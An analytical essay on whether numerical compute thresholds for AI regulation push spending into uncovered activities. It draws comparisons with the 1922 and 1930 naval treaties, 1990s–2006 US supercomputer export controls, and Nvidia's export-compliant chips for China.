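# Do Threshold Limits on AI Compute Shift Investment to What They Leave Uncovered?

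## How a limit on AI compute works and how spending can move around it

Compute is the calculation that goes into making and running an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2022 governments have set rules for large amounts of it. The United States restricted exports of the fastest AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later a presidential order required American companies to report the training of very large models, and in 2024 the European Union's AI Act placed extra duties on the makers of such models. Each rule sets a numerical threshold. Whatever falls below the threshold, or outside the class of things the rule covers, faces lighter requirements or none, so a company that finds the rule costly has a reason to move its money there. It is hard to establish how often companies do this, and the answer depends a good deal on how the rule defines what it counts.

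### From operations to a working model

A chip's speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and the size of a training run in total floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic. According to Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, reaching the American order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 10,000 of these chips a year.

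The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on a task and penalises those that score badly. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference. Newer "reasoning" systems write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more compute per question.

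These stages use very different amounts of compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. The highest share they knew of was about 14 per cent, excluding one small robotics model. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, earlier improvements in AI came mostly from bigger models and more data, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from using extra compute when the model runs.

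More training compute has tended to produce better models because it allows a larger model, more data or both. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict text, and its average error, called the loss, falls as compute grows. This relationship is so regular that researchers describe it with scaling laws. Models with lower loss usually perform better at tasks such as coding, and more capable models can do more harm if they fail or somebody misuses them. Heim and Koessler describe this chain of correlations from compute to loss to capability to risk, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because each correlation is loose. Compute is still a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider, such as a cloud provider, can check it without seeing the model.

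Each step up in capability also requires multiplying compute several times over, rather than adding a fixed amount. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes from this that a developer who gives up a large share of its compute loses less capability than one might expect. This affects how much capability a developer gives up by staying under a compute threshold.

### Quantity, line and category

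A threshold limit on AI compute has three parts: a measured quantity, a threshold, and the category of things the threshold applies to. In Executive Order 14110, which the United States issued in October 2023, the quantity was the number of operations used in training. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data and 10²⁶ for all others. Whether a developer had to report a model trained with 10²⁵ operations to the government therefore depended on whether its data counted as "primarily" biological sequence data.

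The order covered hardware too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) says companies had to report any computing cluster that ran faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and stood in a single data centre. On a literal reading, the same machines split between two data centres would fall outside the rule.

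Each part of a compute limit gives developers a different way to avoid the limit. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that compute thresholds could encourage developers to stay under the number instead of addressing the risk. Cohere builds models, so it has an interest in how they are regulated, but it is easy to show how developers could do this.

A developer planning a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations can avoid a limit at 10²⁶ by trimming the run to 0.95 × 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler consider compute difficult to circumvent, because with a given algorithm less compute means a less capable model. This is persuasive for deep cuts, but less so for this one, which is about a fifth. The largest training runs were growing roughly fourfold a year when they wrote, so the cut corresponds to about two months of growth.

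A developer can get around a limit on one stage of training by spending more on another. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on pre-training loss, along with other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, a rival developer, that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore comply with a limit on loss alone and put its money into reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the limit as part of a wider set.

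Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Somebody must then decide which activities count, and a company could relabel an experiment as safety research or product development and run it unchanged. Westover and Sheffield settle for a definition that errs towards counting too much. They reject the simplest defence, counting everything an AI company does, because companies should be able to spend the remaining compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads information about them.

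### Reports, licences and caps

How hard a company tries to stay below a compute threshold depends on the obligations that apply above it. A reporting duty is the mildest of these. Under the 2023 order, a company had to notify the government of a large training run, describe how it protected the model from theft, and share the results of any red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The order did not require red-teaming, but Heim and Koessler observe that a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible, so the actual burden was greater than the reporting itself. The AI Act requires more. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider may also argue that the model poses no systemic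 risk even though it exceeds the threshold.

Under a licensing rule, a company needs permission first, and the authority may refuse. Sastry and colleagues record proposals to require a licence for access to very large amounts of compute, and the objection that this would shield established firms from competition. An export ban amounts to a licence that the authority denies to a whole class of buyers. The American rules of October 2022 prohibited the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. Later versions identified these chips chiefly by total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. Completing audits and forms does not allow a chip maker to sell a prohibited chip to these customers, so it must sell them something else or lose the sale.

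An absolute cap applies to everyone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods for international AI agreements, separates strict thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals it compares give figures, and their strict thresholds for training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The three proposals with both kinds of threshold all set the strict one a hundred times higher than the regulated one. This is consistent with Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, other things equal.

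### What a developer gains by staying below

The following figures are invented. A law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer plans a model of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and expects to earn $400 million from it, after all costs except those the law imposes. It could shrink the training run to just below the threshold, but the weaker model would earn $40 million less, even after the savings on compute. Or it could keep pre-training below the threshold and recover most of the lost capability through extra post-training, which this law does not count. The extra post-training would cost $20 million, and the model would still be slightly weaker, which would reduce sales by $5 million. The cheaper way to stay below the threshold therefore costs $25 million.

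*C* is a developer's cost of complying above the threshold, and *L* is the smallest loss it could take by staying below it. The developer switches to staying below only if *C* is greater than *L*.

| Rule above the line (invented figures) | Expected cost of crossing | Cost of staying below | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | $2m | $25m | Cross |
| Report, audits and stronger security | $40m | $25m | Stay below |
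| Licence, 10% chance of refusal | $22.5m | $25m | Apply |
| Licence, 30% chance of refusal | $27.5m | $25m | Stay below |
| Ban | No lawful price | $25m | Stay below |

The licence rows assume that applying and waiting cost $20 million whatever the outcome, and that a developer whose application fails falls back on the $25 million substitute. If the chance of refusal is *p*, the expected cost of applying is 20 + 25*p*, in millions, which exceeds the cost of the substitute when *p* is above 20 per cent. A regulator can therefore push developers below the threshold just by being unpredictable, without changing the fee or the waiting time.

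Under a ban, the developer cannot lawfully pay to cross the line, so *C* no longer matters. The developer uses the substitute if the project would still make money with it, which requires *L* to be less than $400 million, and gives the project up if *L* is higher. Suppose the substitute were poor and *L* rose to $100 million. Under the $40 million duty, the developer would go back to crossing the line and complying. Under the ban, it would use the poor substitute and have a strong reason to spend money on improving it.

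A developer might also break the law, in which case *C* is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, plus the cost of concealment. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this is unlikely for frontier models, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and lie to the government about it with a good chance of being caught.

A developer planning a run just above the threshold loses little by trimming it, while one that wants 10²⁷ operations would have to give up nine-tenths of them to stay below 10²⁶. Any response to the threshold itself should therefore appear mostly among runs planned close to it. A reporting duty alone should shift very little spending, because filing a few forms costs little compared with the run. Heim and Koessler estimated the compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations at $70 million, assuming an optimistic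 rental price and excluding staff. *L*, the loss from staying below the threshold, falls as uncounted inputs become better at replacing counted ones, so a duty that once had no effect may begin to shift spending even though its text has not changed.

### Substitution and coincidence

A shift that follows a limit counts as substitution only if it would not have happened without the limit. Heim and Koessler draw a similar distinction, describing developers who need less compute thanks to better algorithms as "natural progress rather than active circumvention". Substitution is hard to measure because researchers can't observe what would have happened without the limit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that post-training rose from 10 to 40 per cent of a developer's compute after a limit on pre-training. If it would have reached 30 per cent anyway, the limit accounts for only ten percentage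 points of the rise. Statistical tests, such as a search for models bunched just under a threshold, also require an estimate of how many models would have been there without it.

OpenAI's record shows how easily a shift with other causes could be mistaken for the effect of a limit. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the company's published loss figures as evidence that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. If a limit on pre-training loss had existed in 2023, this would look like spending moving to the stage the limit didn't cover, but Pachocki didn't propose such a limit until November 2026. The 10²⁶ reporting threshold was in force for part of that period, so dates alone cannot rule out that it had some influence. Still, post-training was attractive enough to pursue without a limit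 on loss.

Models trained below a threshold present the same problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some at the frontier of capability. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his remarks. He added that Anthropic had recommended since June lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, a change he thought might affect Anthropic more than most developers. A company that kept its training runs small to avoid a threshold would be unlikely to ask for a lower one. But this is Anthropic's own account, and developers mostly keep such figures secret.

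A training threshold can still work when developers really do shift spending below it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, states two conditions for an effective threshold: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold must remain non-dangerous. While both conditions hold, a developer that shrinks its model to avoid the rule builds a non-dangerous model, as the regulator would want.

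Some proposals are meant to move spending out of the restricted activity. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate their plan with a company that cuts research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute and devotes 51 per cent to serving customers. The danger is that the company continues capability research on compute it labels as serving customers.

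A harmless exemption can also become harmful over time. The American chip controls exempted consumer devices such as gaming chips, to spare uses unrelated to AI data centres. Sastry and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that consumer chips were growing more powerful and could come to serve the purposes the controls were meant to prevent.

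## Earlier limits on warships and supercomputers, 1922–2006

Long before they regulated AI, governments had seen spending shift to what a limit left uncovered and exemptions grow beyond their purpose. In 1922 five naval powers capped their battleships but not their smaller warships. From 1991 the United States used a speed formula to decide which computers needed an export licence, while buyers learned to link together slower machines that didn't need one.

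### The Washington treaty and the 10,000-ton cruiser

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build more battleships than they could comfortably pay for. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy to limit "capital ships", meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore over 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the signatories could not start building one for ten years.

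The tonnage limits applied to "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, guns, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. A designer could therefore give a ship more fuel, and so more range, while using little more of the navy's allowance.

The category boundary mattered more. A capital ship was any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. Aircraft carriers had their own definition and totals. A signatory could build as many other warships as it liked, provided each stayed within both limits. A cruiser of exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns was thus the most powerful ship a signatory could build in unlimited numbers.

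The negotiators did block some other ways around the totals. A signatory could not build oversized warships for a foreign customer or transfer its own warships to a foreign navy. In peacetime it could not prepare merchant ships for conversion into warships, except by strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches.

Japan made heavy use of the freedom to build cruisers. By 1927 it had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, against 155,000 for the United States, according to Hoffman (1991), a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy. The ships also grew towards the maximum permitted size. The Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships, according to the historian Sadao Asada, quoted in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022). The historian Stephen Roskill held that the conference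 had ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament of the class. Some Japanese cruisers exceeded the limit, and Hoffman reports that Japan understated the displacement of new ships by as much as 3,000 tons.

### Redirected, or reduced?

Costlow concludes that the treaty shifted the competition instead of ending it. In Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon calls the ten-year building holiday a "fiction" because the signatories kept competing in heavy cruisers and submarines.

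Krepon's own figures allow a more favorable view of the treaty. Under it, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. Japan's whole modern cruiser force in 1927, including ships it would have built anyway, equaled about half the tonnage it had given up, and the American force equaled a fifth. Even if the treaty had caused all of this cruiser building, each navy would have added less tonnage in cruisers than it gave up in capital ships.

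The comparison is rough because cruisers and battleships did not cost the same per ton. The tonnage given up also overstates the saving. Hoffman notes that the powers scrapped 66 vessels, most outmoded or unfinished, and navies would soon have retired the outmoded ones without a treaty.

Without a treaty, the United States would probably have built about as many cruisers as it did. Congress had already slowed the wartime building programme before the conference met. Between 1923 and 1932 it authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, fewer than the treaties allowed. The American navy was as free to build cruisers as the Japanese navy, but Congress would not pay for them. A cap set higher than a government plans to spend frees no money for anything else. Hoffman thinks the same was true of Britain, where the cabinet decided in 1919 to stop all warship construction in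 progress. Costlow, however, says that Britain, like Japan, moved its production into cruisers.

Japan is a harder case because it may not have been able to afford the battleships it planned. Its navy wanted eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, but Costlow quotes the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, as saying there was "no chance" of building them. If he was right, the treaty had less battleship money to redirect. Costlow argues both that arms control mostly ratifies decisions governments have already made and that it pushed the competition into new areas, and in Japan's case these claims can be only partly reconciled. Japan's naval budget had grown nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, so it might have managed a smaller battleship programme, which would have competed with cruisers for funds. The treaty probably did raise Japanese cruiser building, but by less than the totals for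 1927 suggest. Its influence on the ships' design is easier to see, because they grew towards the limits it set.

The evidence that the treaty caused a shift in investment is better for aircraft carriers, because the American navy left a record of what it wanted. The treaty capped carriers loosely. It allowed the United States 135,000 tons of carriers when the country had only one, of 12,000 tons, and it let each power convert two capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States converted two into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, which in Hoffman's view existed only because of the treaty. The navy's general board ranked modernising battleships first among its budget requests and new carriers last. In 1934, as the limits neared their end, the navy asked for seven battleships and one carrier.

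Without the limits, then, the admirals would have bought more battleships and fewer carriers. In the Second World War the carrier proved far more useful than the battleship. Those who defend redirection as a saving assume that a navy pushed into a different kind of ship becomes less dangerous as well as cheaper to run, which was not true in this case.

### London, 1930: a new line drawn at 6.1 inches

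The powers met again in London in 1930 and set separate tonnage totals for cruisers. The new treaty classed cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches as heavy and those with smaller guns as light. Another article, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, changed 6 inches to 6.1 (155 millimetres) in the older rules on carriers' guns. According to Hoffman, the treaty allowed Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines.

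A navy that had used up its heavy cruiser allowance could still build large cruisers if it fitted them with smaller guns. Japan did so with the Mogami class, begun in 1931, whose ships were as big as heavy cruisers but carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns instead of ten 8-inch ones. The United States followed with the Brooklyn class, of about 10,000 tons and fifteen 6-inch guns. Both classes legally counted as light cruisers. After the treaties had lapsed, Japan replaced the Mogamis' turrets and gave each ship ten 8-inch guns, which made them heavy cruisers in practice. A shipyard can change a ship's guns far more easily than its hull, so a boundary based on guns was easier to cross later than one based on hull size.

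Still, the London treaty left much less room than the Washington treaty. It capped total tonnage for light cruisers as well, and every Mogami counted against Japan's cap, so the navy could change the type of cruiser it built but could not keep adding tonnage. Hoffman credits the treaty with reducing Japanese construction of smaller warships, which fell to postwar lows in 1930 and 1931. He adds that the liberal government of the time was cutting spending as well as enforcing the treaty, so the treaty does not account for the whole decline. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty system two years later.

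### Rating a supercomputer

The United States controlled computer exports to keep machines useful for designing weapons away from certain countries without damaging its own computer industry. From 1991 the Commerce Department rated each computer by its "composite theoretical performance", expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the rating indicated a machine's raw speed in principle, not its actual performance on a particular task.

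The licensing threshold depended on the buyer's country. Tier 3, the most restricted group of countries to which American firms could still sell in any quantity, had 50 members in 1996, including China, Russia, India and Israel. In January of that year, civilian buyers in tier 3 countries could obtain computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. By August 2000 the threshold was 28,000 MTOPS for both. GAO reported in 2002 that the president had raised it from 85,000 to 190,000 that January.

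For civilian buyers, this was a 27-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months. Ordinary computers were improving fast too. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, put most new desktops of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Many of them would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule.

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials arrived at the figure of 28,000 by asking the industry what it expected to sell over the following months. Manufacturers expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001, so the government set the threshold slightly above that. A researcher looking for products bunched under a threshold might therefore find many computers just below 28,000 MTOPS and suppose that their makers had held them back to avoid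 licensing, when in fact the government had chosen the number to exempt them.

The auditors objected that this method provided little information about security. The law required the president to tell Congress about every potential military use of the computers newly freed from export controls and its effect on American security. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report of August 2000 covered 22. The government had defended an earlier increase, in 1999, by calling the machines "widely available" and their export "uncontrollable", but GAO told Congress that no law or regulation defined either term. GAO made the same complaint about the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. According to *GAO*, an IT World Canada news report on the audit, the administration had pointed to forthcoming systems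 with 32 Intel processors, but the auditors found the increase "not adequately justified".

### Linking uncontrolled machines

While officials adjusted the threshold for single computers, buyers could combine several into a cluster. Software and a network join the computers in a cluster so that they work on different parts of a problem at the same time. GAO reported that by May 1999 people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold that the president announced the following year. The parts were readily available and none needed a licence, so GAO called the control system "ineffective".

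Clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel supercomputers, according to an analysis by Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. Operating a cluster was harder than building one, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. The laboratory thought this would be less of a problem for China and India, which had plenty of skilled workers at low wages. A limit on single machines could still work for the few problems that did not run well on clusters, either because nobody could divide them into parallel pieces or because the answer was needed too quickly on a battlefield.

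The evidence suggests that export controls played a small part in the move to clusters. GAO's report shows two clusters, one at a research centre in India, where the controls applied, and the other at Clemson University in South Carolina, where they did not. American universities and companies built clusters because they were cheap. McLoughlin and Fergusson trace the method to American military research in the 1960s, and its wider commercial use in the 1990s to the demands of very large calculations. The licensing rule gave an Indian laboratory one more reason to choose a cluster, but the laboratory might have chosen one anyway because of the price.

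Buyers had few other ways to get around the rule. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on work done in 1998, found that foreign suppliers did not offer tier 3 countries unrestricted computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and that American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign rivals there. The controls did restrict what these countries could buy as a single machine, but they failed because buyers no longer needed to get their computing power from one machine.

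In 2000 GAO collected twelve ideas for a better system, most of which did not address clusters of linked computers. One was to rate a computer by the number of processors it could hold. Under the existing rule, a seller could export a machine with room for four processors but only one installed, and the buyer could add three uncontrolled processors later. Rating it as a four-processor machine would have prevented this, but the buyer could still have linked several complete computers together. Another idea was to control the switches and interface cards that join computers, but officials and manufacturers said that factories all over the world already made them.

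### The formula of 2006

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the MTOPS formula on 24 April 2006. The rule followed an agreement among the 40 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, faulted the old formula for treating cheap commodity systems and specialised supercomputers as alike. The formula included operations on short numbers, which low-cost chips performed in quantity for graphics and sound, and this could overstate a system's value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two.

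The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the number of such operations per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second to get a rate *R*. A weight *W* then reflects the type of processor, and the exporter adds up the results:

APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. These weights roughly match the share of peak speed that each type reached on real applications. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), where a teraflop is a trillion operations per second. Exports to tier 3 countries needed a licence above 0.75 WT.

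The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) tells exporters, when rating a system, to combine processors joined by specially designed, proprietary networks, but not those joined by industry-standard ones such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. An Ethernet cluster therefore gets the rating of its fastest single computer.

The guide's worked examples use a processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completes two operations per cycle. Its rate is 0.0052 trillion operations per second, so its rating is 0.3 × 0.0052, or 0.00156 WT. Applied to systems of 1,024 processors, the rules give these results:

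| System with 1,024 processors | How the processors connect | Rating | Above 0.75 WT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 four-processor servers | Ethernet | 0.00624 WT | No |
| Cray XT3, same processor speed | Proprietary network | 1.6 WT | Yes |
| Cray X1E, vector processors | Proprietary network | 16.6 WT | Yes |

The first two systems have the same peak number of operations per second, yet one has a rating 256 times higher. A buyer in China could add any number of servers to the first without changing its rating, but the second would cross the threshold at its 481st processor.

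The bureau made this retreat deliberately, writing that the 0.75 WT threshold took account of the Chinese commodity clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers. Since it could not keep that level of computing from China, it concentrated on specialised machines that few companies made and that did some military work better than clusters did. The guide adds that the old formula had never required exporters to add up the performance of the machines in standard clusters, so the new rule kept that exemption and built the rest of the system around it. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president had again not given Congress the full security assessment that the law required.

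The new formula also had a gap that mattered little in 2006. It gives a rating of zero to any processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers, however fast the processor is. This made sense for weapons simulations, which need high precision. But AI training relies largely on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the formula would have left out most of the speed of a chip designed for AI training.

### From hulls and machines to AI compute

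Both limits left open an alternative that was at first clearly worse than what they restricted. A cruiser could not fight a battleship on equal terms, and a cluster of computers lost much of its speed to communication between machines. Each alternative became more attractive as designers worked on it, whether or not the limit had prompted them. The authorities then changed the rules in opposite directions. In London, the naval powers extended their limits on total tonnage to the ships they had left out, but this required all the main builders to agree, and it collapsed when Japan withdrew. The American government stopped trying to restrict clusters and kept control of what it could still restrict. This needed less cooperation but left more computing power uncontrolled each year.

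Owners can turn AI compute to another use more quickly than they could warships or supercomputers. A navy could not combine cruisers into a battleship, and even changing the guns on a Mogami-class cruiser took months in a dockyard. The Washington treaty also required each power to tell the others when it laid the keel of a new capital ship or carrier, and how large the ship would be. Computers in a cluster were easier to combine, but the owner still had to buy a network and accept that some problems would run badly.

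An AI developer has already done that work. Its chips sit in clusters built for training, which divides well into parallel pieces, and the same chips can run pre-training one week and reinforcement learning or customer requests the next. Switching requires only different software, and an outsider watching the building would see no change. The developer may also be able to pool chips at several sites. Japan needed years to build the cruisers it was free to build, but a developer that found a similar gap in a compute limit could start using it with hardware it already owned.

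## The first chip export limits and the chips built to fit them, 2022–2023

The formula the United States used to rate computers for export did not count calculations with the low-precision numbers used in AI, so in October 2022 the government added a separate limit for AI chips, which measured each chip instead of the whole computer. Within about a month, Chinese server makers were offering a chip that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had modified to stay just under the limit. The government rewrote the limit a year later, and just over three weeks after that, Nvidia had samples of three more chips for China.

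### The two tests of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip met two tests. The bureau would presume against granting a licence.

For one test, the exporter multiplied the chip's peak processing speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it worked on. The chip met the test if the result was at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second reaches this threshold, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. AI chips can often do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the length gives a similar score in either format.

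The other test was bandwidth, the rate at which data moves. A chip met it if its connections to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, adding both directions together and leaving out connections to the chip's own working memory.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, 4 per cent above the processing threshold. Its links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the bandwidth threshold. Officials seem to have based both thresholds on this chip.

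A plausible reason for the bandwidth test is that training a large model takes thousands of chips that keep exchanging results, so a chip with slow links is less useful for it. The test also excluded gaming cards, which can be very fast but don't need fast links. But because the control covered only chips that met both tests, a maker could avoid it by failing whichever test was cheaper to fail.

### A slower link

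Nvidia stayed under the export limits by slowing the links on its chips. In August 2022 the government had warned the company by letter that its best chips would need licences, which put about $400 million in quarterly sales at risk, according to Fortune (2023). The A800 entered production in the third quarter of that year, Euronews (2022) reported. It kept the A100's processing power, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second point mattered because the rule also covered chips that users could program to reach 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of the newer H100 with links cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

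Slower links add little to training time because chips can often exchange data while they calculate. Suppose, with invented figures, that each step of a training run takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 milliseconds of exchange. Cutting the links' speed by a third, as in the A800, lengthens the exchange to 30 milliseconds. If the exchange happens during the arithmetic, the step still takes 100 milliseconds. If the chips have to wait for it, the step grows from 120 to 130 milliseconds, or 8 per cent. The H800's deeper cut would lengthen the step by at most 21 per cent. Cutting processing speed by a third would lengthen the arithmetic to 150 milliseconds, which no scheduling could avoid. The fast links also join only nearby chips, usually those in one server. Traffic between servers generally runs over a separate, slower network, which Nvidia's change did not affect.

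The evidence on how much performance the modified chips actually lost is mostly judgement. In *Wafer Wars*, the chip-industry analysts Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe the chips as having "near identical performance" in real AI applications, but they cite no test. In 2023 the bureau wrote that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. Its view carries more weight because it reflected badly on the government's original rule. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later surprised American policymakers with its V3 and R1 models. IFP, an American think tank, reports that DeepSeek trained them largely on H800s and H20s, the H20 being a later Nvidia chip for China. DeepSeek's success shows that the H800 was good enough for advanced work, though not that it matched the H100. The company's chief executive still named the bans on advanced chips as its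 main problem.

Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 as chips for China, and the export rule is the only plausible reason for their design, because a slower link gave buyers no benefit. The cause of this redesign is therefore much clearer than the cause of the move to cheap computer clusters in the 1990s. *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Intel made a similar change to its Gaudi 2 chip.

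Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China by October 2023. Most of these sales probably replaced sales of A100s and H100s, so Chinese customers were still buying much the same product, which the redesign had moved into a different legal category. Reclassification like this defeats a limit more completely than a shift to a worse alternative does.

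### The formula of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the bandwidth test, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. It kept the processing score with clearer instructions and a new name, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chip makers count it as two operations, which is why the TPP formula includes a 2. Data-sheet speeds already include this doubling, so TPP is usually the data-sheet speed multiplied by the bit length. The exporter must use the chip's highest score in any number format and leave out any speed gained from sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero.

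The rule added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the processing. The two measures together sort data-centre chips bound for China as follows:

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Free | Free | Notify | Licence |
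| 2,400 to 4,800 | Free | Notify | Notify | Licence |
| 4,800 or more | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The density measure was meant to stop buyers from linking many small chips to equal a few large ones. For example, a maker could divide a chip with a TPP of 16,000 and a die of 800 square millimetres into five chips, each with a TPP of 3,200 and a die of 160 square millimetres. Each would be below 4,800, but its density would still be 20, so it would need a licence. The maker would have to divide the design into eleven chips to bring each below 1,600, where density no longer matters. It could not sell those eleven on one circuit board, because exporters must add up the performance of everything on a board. A buyer could still link separate boards, but would need more of them and more networking.

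The government could have closed this gap more simply by lowering the main threshold to 1,600. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that officials avoided this because it would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards. Newer chips usually use less energy and do more work per square millimetre, so performance density separates them from older chips with similar total performance.

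The middle band covers chips that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems. To sell them, an exporter notifies the bureau and waits 25 days while officials review the sale. CSET calls this an expedited licence because the officials can refuse the sale, and adds that nobody outside the government knew what standard they would apply.

The bureau also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Before this, a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in a country the rule did not cover. Even after the change, it could still rent the same chips from a foreign cloud company, and CSET expected this to be one of the next gaps the government addressed.

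### Three chips just under three lines

A week after the bureau announced the rule, Patel and colleagues predicted that Nvidia could not design another chip for China to get around it. They thought the density threshold would force the company back to something like the V100, a chip from 2017. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) withdrew the prediction on 9 November in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. Nvidia already had samples of three new chips, the H20, L20 and L2, and planned to mass-produce them within a month.

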